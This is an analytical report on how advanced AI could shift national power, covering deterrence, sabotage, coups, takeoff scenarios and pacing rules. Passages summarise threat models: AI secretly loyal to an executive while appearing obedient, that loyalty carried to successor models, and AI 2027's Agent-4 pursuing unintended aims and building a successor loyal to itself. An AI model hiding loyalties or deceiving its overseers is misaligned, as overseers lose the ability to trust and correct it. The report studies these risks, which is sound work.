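Mazarr draws on earlier RAND research, done for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, that identified seven qualities of competitive societies, including national ambition, widely shared opportunity and a readiness to learn and adapt. AI could strengthen or weaken each of them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American leaders, many people in China took it as proof that the country's scientific ambitions were coming true. But people who let AI do their thinking, or who expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition. Mazarr worries that AI could make a country more powerful by some measures while causing most of its citizens to lose the drive that made it competitive.

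RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* recommends building expertise in AI within government and combining AI with reforms to cut bureaucracy. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that fast adoption can be harmful if the AI causes accidents. In Jackson's scenarios, even a modest advantage in coping with accidents could compound into a decisive one.

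The qualities on Mazarr's list are hard to measure. He calls a learning and adapting society a very abstract idea and says that "you kind of recognize it when you see it", which makes it easy to attribute this quality to a country after it has won. Historians also have other explanations for Britain's success. Robert Allen, for example, argues that labour was expensive and coal was cheap in Britain, so machines that saved labour by burning coal paid for themselves there before they did in France.

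Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the trends many AI company leaders believe in continue. Britain's reforms took at least ten times as long. Mazarr agrees that countries don't have decades this time, and wants schools, companies and local governments to start experimenting now.

Very capable AI might shorten the wait by supplying the missing skills. Machine tools spread slowly partly because colleges had to train the engineers, whereas an organisation could run thousands of copies of an AI engineer as soon as it had the chips. This would remove much of the advantage that Ding attributes to engineering education. It would also help countries that are behind, especially if they could download a model nearly as good as the leader's. If AI made adoption easy everywhere, who gained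 power would depend less on differences in adoption and more on differences in AI ability or computing power.

### Building the physical means

A country with excellent designs for drones or missiles still has to make them. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2023) describes how European powers turned industrial strength into military strength and occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land by 1914. In the Second World War, the United States converted its factories to produce weapons. At the war's height, the Allies made more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers.

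The conversion worked because the factories and skilled workers were already there, which gives some support to Ding's emphasis on diffusion. It also depended on the US government's authority to order carmakers to stop producing cars for civilians, which it did in early 1942. A government without that authority, or with few factories to convert, would have needed much longer.

Computing power is the most important physical asset for AI. An essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Even if China erased the American software lead by stealing the best American model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of it as China if both countries devoted the same share of their compute to running it.

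The supply of new chips is less secure. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. They think a race for superintelligence would make a war over the island more likely. Such a war could leave the United States with the chips it already had and very few new ones.

### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that better technology would let one great power conquer another. A country losing a war can still threaten to destroy its attacker's cities. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all the country's nuclear weapons, intercept any that were launched, or block the order to launch them.

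Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop every missile. Preventing all retaliation would require near-perfect success. Suppose a country has 200 hidden missiles and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two missiles survive, and the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

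The calculation assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others'. An AI that found a flaw in the network carrying launch orders might disable all 200 at once. Cyberattacks on command systems could therefore be more dangerous than better ways of finding submarines.

The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that defenders could defeat such attacks with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Some are fairly simple, such as decoys and extra launchers. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an AI's prediction that the attack would work.

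Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh doubt that people can judge whether deterrence would survive, because a superintelligence would have powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues compare the problem to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims either way.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never gave any country the ability to win one. A country that feared a disarming attack might launch early in a crisis. It might also automate the decision to launch, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Weaker states that were falling behind would have the most reason to do this.

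A leader might also be able to get round nuclear deterrence by growing its economy faster than its rivals. Nuclear threats are credible only against things a country would risk its own destruction to prevent. A country would struggle to make a credible nuclear threat over a rival's faster economic growth, even if that growth will eventually leave the rival dominant.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other at an earlier stage. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. A country that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI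 malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

The threat works only if a rival notices the bid in time. Satellites can easily spot data centres, but not a sudden improvement in the software running inside them. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could not tell precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have a harder task, though a well-placed spy might see evidence that the company would keep from outside reviewers.

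Sabotage also has to cause enough damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A year's delay to an AI project could decide the outcome if a rival used the time to catch up. If the damaged project had backup copies of its software and spare data centres, the delay might last only weeks.

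Rivals must also believe that a country would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by the time an explosion was obvious from abroad, it might be nearly over.

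Nobody has clearly said which act would provoke an attack, which makes it hard for the United States to deter China from that act. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse at what point and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project, which suggests that they haven't decided.

### Who commands the systems at home

A country can win the international competition while most of its people, and even its elected government, lose power. CNAS lists five ways AGI could alter the balance of power between the United States and China. Two of them, loss of control over AI and political upheaval, could weaken the country that built AGI.

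Until now, anyone trying to seize a government by force has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Members of the elite units chosen to carry it out refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state might order the army to use AI systems that were personally loyal to that leader and obeyed even illegal orders, and robots with such loyalties would have attacked the parliament in 1991.

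The loyalty could also be secret. An executive at an AI company might train a model to appear obedient to its users while serving the executive. If the army, the police and several ministries later adopted the model, the executive could gain control of all of them. According to the paper, the loyalty might survive from one generation of models to the next, because each AI would help build its successor.

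A small group might not need disloyal AI to seize power if it alone had access to the best systems. A few executives or officials could then use the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while their opponents relied on much weaker AI or on people. This would be most dangerous after a software intelligence explosion, when a model a few months old might be too weak to compete.

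The paper recommends several checks. Developers and governments should agree on rules against using AI to help with a coup, and build those rules into the AI's instructions. Independent experts should test important systems for hidden loyalties. Companies should protect their models against insiders as well as foreign spies, and tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use them. No single person should control all of a country's military AI, and several institutions should have access to the strongest systems, so that one institution can resist another.

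Most of these checks would have to be in place before anyone tried to evade them. A president who already commanded an obedient robot army could ignore the courts, and an executive who controlled the AI used for audits could stop them from revealing an AI's secret loyalty. The checks also depend on the cooperation of the people they constrain, who may sincerely believe they can be trusted with the power.

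The checks can conflict with protecting a lead. Giving legislators, auditors and several agencies access to the best AI increases the number of people who could leak it to a foreign state. Moving all research into one small, secret government project would make leaks less likely, but it would give the people running it the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Letting others use a system without giving them its weights would ease the conflict, though whoever held the weights could still cut off everyone else's access.

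### Whether institutions set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case that institutions will determine how fast AI changes the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper, by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

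In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), when they launched a research organisation to study these questions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They criticise both technological determinists, who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and defenders of the status quo, who want technology to fit existing professions and rules.

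Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist might say that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether regulators can make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. On this view, institutions set the pace, and people can change them. A forecast that assumes today's approval times could therefore be too slow.

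The strongest objection is that a company or a state may not have to wait for society to adopt its AI. A company needs only its own managers' approval to use AI for its research, and a military cyber unit can attack foreign networks without waiting for civilian institutions to change their software. Coup plotters would need to control only a few armed or administrative systems. Anthropic's progress sped up, by METR's estimate, at a time when most American businesses were not using AI.

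Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer, because they doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research even inside a company. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If the gap persists, a company can't rely on AI alone to get far ahead in secret. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and a single good result could weaken this answer considerably.

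Private use of AI doesn't avoid every institution. A company still needs electricity and chips from suppliers, and a state that wants to dominate its rivals still faces their nuclear weapons. The objection that private use bypasses institutions is therefore most serious for forms of power that depend on software and a few people, such as cyberattacks or control of a government. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that institutions will limit economic growth, because growth requires millions of organisations to produce more.

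Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more faith in making society harder to damage than in keeping the models from dangerous actors. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a secret cyber project would have fewer ways to attack a company that had already fixed the flaws in its software. But most of the organisations that need protecting are slow to change, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker might adapt faster.

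## One invented scenario judged by each definition

Institutions affect how soon a new capability changes growth or power, so the same events can give very different results under the capability, economic and strategic definitions. An invented scenario shows exactly how the results differ. Its numbers are not forecasts.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives at the start of year 1, and superintelligence follows twelve months later. World output, which had been growing by 3 percent a year, grows a little faster in year 1 and much faster later, until it doubles in year 8. The leading developer reaches each milestone six months before its nearest rival. Once a developer has superintelligence, its technology advances at ten times the old rate, which is roughly the pace *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts.

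Two variants change only output growth. In one, firms and governments adopt AI slowly. In the other, growth stays at 3 percent for five years and then output doubles in a single year. A third variant keeps the original growth path but lets rivals copy the leader within a month. The table shows each year's growth and, in brackets, the size of the economy relative to the start.

| Year | Original | Slow adoption | Late surge |
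|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% (1.04) | 3% (1.03) | 3% (1.03) |
| 2 | 6% (1.10) | 3% (1.06) | 3% (1.06) |
| 3 | 9% (1.20) | 4% (1.10) | 3% (1.09) |
| 4 | 14% (1.37) | 4% (1.15) | 3% (1.13) |
| 5 | 22% (1.67) | 5% (1.20) | 3% (1.16) |
| 6 | 35% (2.26) | 5% (1.27) | 100% (2.32) |
| 7 | 60% (3.61) | 5% (1.33) | Not specified |
| 8 | 100% (7.22) | 5% (1.39) | Not specified |

### The original scenario

The takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's classes, as *Superintelligence 6* lists them, because twelve months falls within "months or years". Bostrom's starting point is AI that matches people generally, which isn't quite SAR. But the takeoff would still be moderate if general human-level AI came three months after SAR, making it nine months long, or if somebody counted a capable office assistant from three years earlier as human-level, making it four years long.

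Davidson's measure for Open Philanthropy can't be calculated here because the scenario doesn't specify when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, or when the world would have enough chips to run AI on every cognitive task.

The takeoff is slow under Christiano's test. Output grows by a factor of 1.09 × 1.14 × 1.22 × 1.35, or about 2.05, over years 3 to 6, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until year 8. Output also triples over years 4 to 7, so the result doesn't depend on the small margin by which 2.05 exceeds a doubling.

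Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and the scenario may not meet that version of the definition. Output first doubles within two calendar years in years 6 and 7. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* requires the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one starts. On that reading the takeoff is not slow, because output grows by a factor of only 1.83 in the eight years to the end of year 5, three of them at the old 3 percent growth rate. If the longer doubling only has to finish before the shorter one finishes, the takeoff is slow, because output more than doubles in the eight years to the end of year 6.

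The result also depends on how statisticians value research done by AI. A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently Christiano himself, expects that for this reason some ways of measuring output will give a fast takeoff and others a slow one. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs. Suppose statisticians instead valued AI research at what people would earn for the same amount of work, and that in year 1 AI did twice as much work as everyone in the world. People earn roughly half of world output, so this would add 100 percent to it. Output would double in year 1, after growing by only 13 percent over the previous four years, and the takeoff would be fast even though nothing had changed in the factories or laboratories.

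The strategic result depends on the leader's technological lead, which is still only six months at the end of year 1. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old rate, while its rival, still without superintelligence, makes six months of progress. By the middle of year 2, the lead is therefore five years of progress at the old rate, and it stays that size after the rival speeds up too.

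Whether a five-year lead is decisive depends on the measure used. Kokotajlo compares armed forces using chess ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, and that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Suppose an alliance as strong as the Axis starts 300 points below everyone else, and its rating rises in a straight line with its lead, reaching 400 points above them at 30 years. With a five-year lead it would still be 183 points below and have about a one in four chance of winning. It would need a lead of about 13 years for even odds. The ratings are guesses and the straight line is arbitrary, but a five-year lead looks useful without being overwhelming for such an alliance, and a single company would start far lower.

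In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to gauge how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, four to six times the lead in the scenario. The comparison probably overstates the effect of technology, since the coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

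But he also argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The leader in this scenario has such a lead. It alone has superintelligence for six months, and might use it to disable rival forces by hacking before building any new weapons. If AI software improves 1,000-fold between SAR and superintelligence at a steady exponential rate, the leader's software is 32 times better than its rival's at the end of year 1. If each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, it is about 100 times better. Counting years of technological progress leaves out this advantage.

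### Changing one assumption at a time

With slow adoption, output grows by 39 percent in eight years, compared with 27 percent if growth had stayed at 3 percent. Output never doubles within four years, let alone one, so there is no economic takeoff in those eight years. At 5 percent a year after that, it would reach twice its starting level in year 16. SAR and superintelligence still arrive on the same dates, so the takeoff is still moderate by Bostrom's classes. The developer's technological lead is also the same, though a government as slow to adopt AI as everyone else might get little military use from that lead.

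If rivals copy the leader within a month, the lead equals ten months of progress at the old rate, because progress is now ten times faster. On the chess-rating assumptions, the alliance's chance of beating everyone else falls from 26 percent to 17 percent, barely above the 15 percent it would have with no lead. The leader's software would be only two or three times better than its rivals' at the end of year 1.

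Shared progress can also shrink a lead, as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains. If a developer got six months ahead and public discoveries then made everyone ten times faster, its lead would shrink to about 18 days. A report that a developer is "six months ahead" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the lead was measured and what is driving progress.

In the late surge, output grows by 13 percent over the four years before it doubles in year 6, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. AI Impacts found only two apparent precedents for a fast takeoff, and both ended by 3000 BC. One roughly coincided with the beginning of agriculture, and the estimates for it are sparse.

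The late surge is also far from the boundary between fast and slow. In the same comment, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent when he proposed the test, but nearly all of that probability was for futures close to the boundary. He would presumably think a jump from 3 percent growth to 100 percent much less likely.

The economy is almost the same size in both versions at the end of year 6, at 2.32 times its starting size in the "fast" late surge and 2.26 times in the "slow" original. For the first five years, the economy is larger in the slow version, and by the end of year 5 the difference is 44 percent.

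### What a policymaker would make of each result

| Scenario and test | Calculation | Result | What an outside observer would have seen by the end of year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Bostrom's classes | 12 months from SAR to superintelligence | Moderate | Whatever AI the developer chose to release, perhaps not its best |
| Original, Christiano's test | Output grows 2.05-fold over years 3 to 6, before doubling in year 8 | Slow | World growth of 4% |
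| Original, strategic test | 0.5 years × 10 = 5 years of old-rate progress | Possibly decisive | No new weapons, and no reliable measure of the lead |
| Slow adoption, Christiano's test | Output grows 39% in eight years | No economic takeoff | World growth of 3%, as before |
| Quick copying, strategic test | One month × 10 = 10 months of old-rate progress | Probably not decisive | Several developers with similar AI, if they released it |
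| Late surge, Christiano's test | Output grows 13% in four years, then doubles in one | Fast | World growth of 3%, as before |

Little in the last column would alarm a finance ministry. World output has grown by more than 4 percent in several years this century, and by about 6 percent in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, so even the original scenario's second year could be mistaken for a good recovery.

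A minister who knew only that the takeoff was moderate would plan for months or years. In this scenario there is probably time for an emergency order but not a new law, though the minister might think both were possible. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The minister would also not know what to expect for jobs or tax revenue, because the takeoff counts as moderate whether the economy grows sevenfold or by 39 percent.

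"Slow" would be more dangerous to act on because it suggests that the government can watch growth rise and respond in stages, but superintelligence arrives when growth is only 4 percent. Nobody could confirm that the takeoff was slow until the end of year 6, five years after superintelligence. Kokotajlo's point of no return could fall anywhere in those five years, or earlier.

The original scenario also meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but not for the reason he expected one, because the most powerful systems come first and the economy changes afterwards. A policymaker who took "slow" to mean that society would get years of practice with weaker AI would be wrong.

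The country's lead is five years in technology but six months in calendar time, so a defence official told only that it has a five-year lead might overestimate how much time it has to spare. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to keep a lead partly so they can use some of it for safety, and he suggests that a developer might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. In the original scenario, that pause would use up the whole lead. With quick copying, the developer would be five months behind by the end of the pause unless its rivals paused too.

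Quick copying might still reassure an official worried mainly about one country dominating the rest. But several actors would then have superintelligence within weeks of its invention, so any agreement to control it would need more signatories and much faster negotiations. Building superintelligence first also doesn't guarantee the ability to dominate everyone else. KatjaGrace points out that AI systems could together far exceed the rest of humanity's abilities without giving any one actor a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies. The scenario's six-month lead would matter much less if the developer sold copies to governments on every continent.

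If adoption is slow, a government that relied on growth figures would probably treat AI as an ordinary technology. That would be reasonable for a pension forecast, since output after eight years is only 10 percent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to protect the developer's models from theft, because the models are as capable as in the original scenario.

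The late surge could mislead a policymaker twice. At the end of year 5, growth would still be 3 percent, which would seem to support those who had said AI would never transform the economy. A year later the takeoff would count as fast, and the policymaker might conclude that nobody had had time to prepare, even though superintelligence had existed for four years before the surge began.

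## Published scenarios and the policy choices built into them

Researchers also work out what governments and companies should do about AI by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of one way events could unfold. Because a scenario puts events in order, readers can see which decisions the outcome depends on. They can't see this from a probability alone. For example, a minister can't tell from a forecast that superintelligence is 50 percent likely by 2030 whether to spend money this year on protecting AI models from theft. A scenario in which a rival steals a model in February and has nearly caught up by October at least gives the minister a reason to spend it.

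Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts mainly to build scenarios. They think planners should prepare for AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan. For example, if AI automated more than half of AI research, governments would have to revise any plan that assumed AGI was far off.

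Planners often write several contrasting scenarios. GO-Science, the British government's science office, built the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* by combining six factors that it considered both influential and very uncertain. CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly to provoke thought. RAND has described eight futures with AGI. In one, "The New '90s", centralised development leaves the United States far ahead, while in another, "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. None of these sets gives probabilities, and listing five scenarios doesn't imply that each has a one in five chance.

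The main danger of a scenario is that added details make it feel more likely but make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about the same break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although the two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has about an 11 percent chance of happening as written.

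### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes how AI might develop up to and beyond superintelligence. Its authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, but 2027 was only the single year they considered most likely for AGI. Their median dates were later, so they thought AGI would probably take longer than it does in the story.

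The leading company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 to 2026 | OpenBrain builds Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 learns continuously, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
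| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes as well as the best people, much faster and in huge numbers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4 has aims its developers did not intend |

The story splits into two endings in October, when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 for research while China is about two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the government and army come to rely on that successor, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it is untrustworthy, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The US government also gives OpenBrain most of the computing power held by its American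 competitors, which helps OpenBrain slow down without losing its lead. AI remains under human control, but a very small group holds most of the power.

Both endings describe a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification, because the slowdown delays superintelligence by only a few months. The committee's decision changes who ends up in control far more than it changes the speed, so a forecast that gave only dates would barely distinguish the two endings.

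The outcome of AI 2027 also depends on choices written into earlier parts of the story. The theft of Agent-2 in February leaves the committee little time in October. If OpenBrain had protected Agent-2 and stayed eight months ahead, it could have spent half a year investigating Agent-4 and still been first. The public sees weaker models than the ones doing the research, so hardly anyone outside can object until somebody leaks the memo. The government gets involved only after OpenBrain has a system that might be dangerous.

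Some of these assumptions look reasonable in late 2026. Lifland and colleagues still think that if a company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soon, China could probably steal the training methods and perhaps the model itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. But the scenario includes nothing like the public requests for limits that the heads of the leading companies made in autumn 2026. If those requests lead to rules, the decision that separates the scenario's endings could come earlier and involve many more people.

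### How reality has compared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and found most qualitative predictions on schedule. In July, they revised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 percent.

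The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than a leading company does in the scenario. The average also depends on how the grades are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred method, which averages over categories, gives 58 to 66 percent, while the mean over individual predictions is 75 percent.

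The scenario runs for about 33 months, from its publication to the end of 2027, when superintelligence exists. At 65 percent of that pace, the same events would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would take 44 months, until about the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the end of takeoff later, in mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

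In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The 65 and 75 percent figures measure how far a mix of quantities, including benchmark scores, valuations and computing power, had moved since April 2025. The November figure measures how much AI was speeding up research at that moment. Several of the graded quantities hardly depend on that speedup. For instance, faster research doesn't make investors value a company more highly in the same month.

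In February, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo judged to be behind the scenario, but the November estimate put it ahead. Some of this apparent acceleration could come from a change in how it was measured. The February grade was low mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had reduced their own estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, whereas the November estimate came from outsiders who had seen internal data. If the November estimate is right, it matters more for the rest of the scenario than the earlier lag does, because everything that happens in the scenario's 2027 follows from AI speeding up research.

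### *AI 2040* and an agreement to go slower

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what its writers think should happen. In this scenario, which they call Plan A, the US and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it "a wish list". It can't be graded like a prediction, because it might still have been good advice even if the two governments never reach an agreement.

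A commentary, *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes Plan A as an argument that controlling superintelligence requires a treaty on computing power because voluntary promises by companies won't be enough. Advanced chips are easier to limit than ideas because they come from few factories and inspectors can count them. Limiting the chips available for AI research would also slow the feedback loop as long as researchers still needed experiments, even if AI could supply unlimited thinking.

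The effect of such a treaty on takeoff depends on when its limits begin. If they prevent anyone from building an SAR until the late 2030s, the timeline is longer, but the takeoff afterwards could still be quick. If they begin after an SAR exists, the takeoff itself lasts years. In either case, firms would have much longer to adopt weaker AI before superintelligence arrived, so output would be more likely to grow first, as Christiano expected. An observer might then call the takeoff slow by every measure, even though the technology would have allowed a fast one.

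The treaty would also change the distribution of power. If each government can check what the other's chips are doing, neither can easily get far ahead in secret, and a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely. But the two governments would decide who may do advanced AI research, which would give them great power over companies and over countries outside the agreement. A group opposed to any concentration of power might find this almost as worrying as a race.

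Cheating would be less useful under a limit than under a ban. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would be small compared with the legal projects of two superpowers. If governments instead dismantled the industry that makes AI chips, those hidden chips might be among the most powerful left in the world.

The scenario can only assume the agreement, which is the hardest part. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

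### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, players make the decisions that a writer would make in a written scenario. According to RAND's Rich Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times over about a year. Each exercise lasted two hours and they added up to more than 1,400 player hours, so a typical one had 13 or 14 players. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, with the players acting as the principals committee of the US National Security Council.

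*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They debated what to do, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. They then heard that a leading American company had asked for government support after crossing a threshold it said was AGI.

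The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Predd and colleagues don't give the players' definitions, but different definitions could lead to different advice. Congress would have time to hold hearings if the company had built a capable office assistant, but hearings would come too late if it had built an SAR and superintelligence might be months away. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

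The players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or holding back China's. Those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a company's claim to have AGI was true.

Six runs with a non-random sample of players can't show how a real administration would behave. They also don't show whether the players' definitions of AGI shaped their policies or the other way around. A player who already wanted to confront China might define AGI as something that demands immediate action to justify doing so. The designers also chose the 12-month deadline, so the exercises are evidence about how people react to a short deadline, but not about whether they will face one.

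### What a waiting period would add

Forecasts of takeoff usually assume that technology determines the speed of research. Governments and companies could also set it by pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

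*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, allow outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a model it considered too dangerous. A company that built a significantly more capable model would also have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

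Suppose a takeoff would last 12 months without waits and involve four such models. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each model would add about 8 to 12 months, so the takeoff would last 20 to 24 months if nothing useful happened during the waits.

Research would continue during the waits, however, with the help of older models. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In a 90-day wait the company does 180 days' worth of research at the human pace instead of 270. When it can use the new model, it needs 30 days to make up the missing 90. The real delay from each wait is

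delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. In this example, four 90-day waits delay the end of takeoff by four months and four 60-day waits by less than three. The rule has more effect when each model is a bigger improvement. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would cost 81 days. A waiting period would therefore slow an explosive takeoff by more than a gentle one, which is a point in its favour.

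Lifland got similar results from the AI Futures Project's full model, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The table gives the delays to SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Length of wait | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

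Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day version. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, but research continued. Lifland estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the forecasting model that did not predict November's acceleration.

The wording of the rule could matter as much as the length of the wait. If the rule applied only to models with "significantly greater" abilities, a company might release ten slightly better models and never have to wait. If it applied to every improvement, regulators would have to check which model had written each piece of research code.

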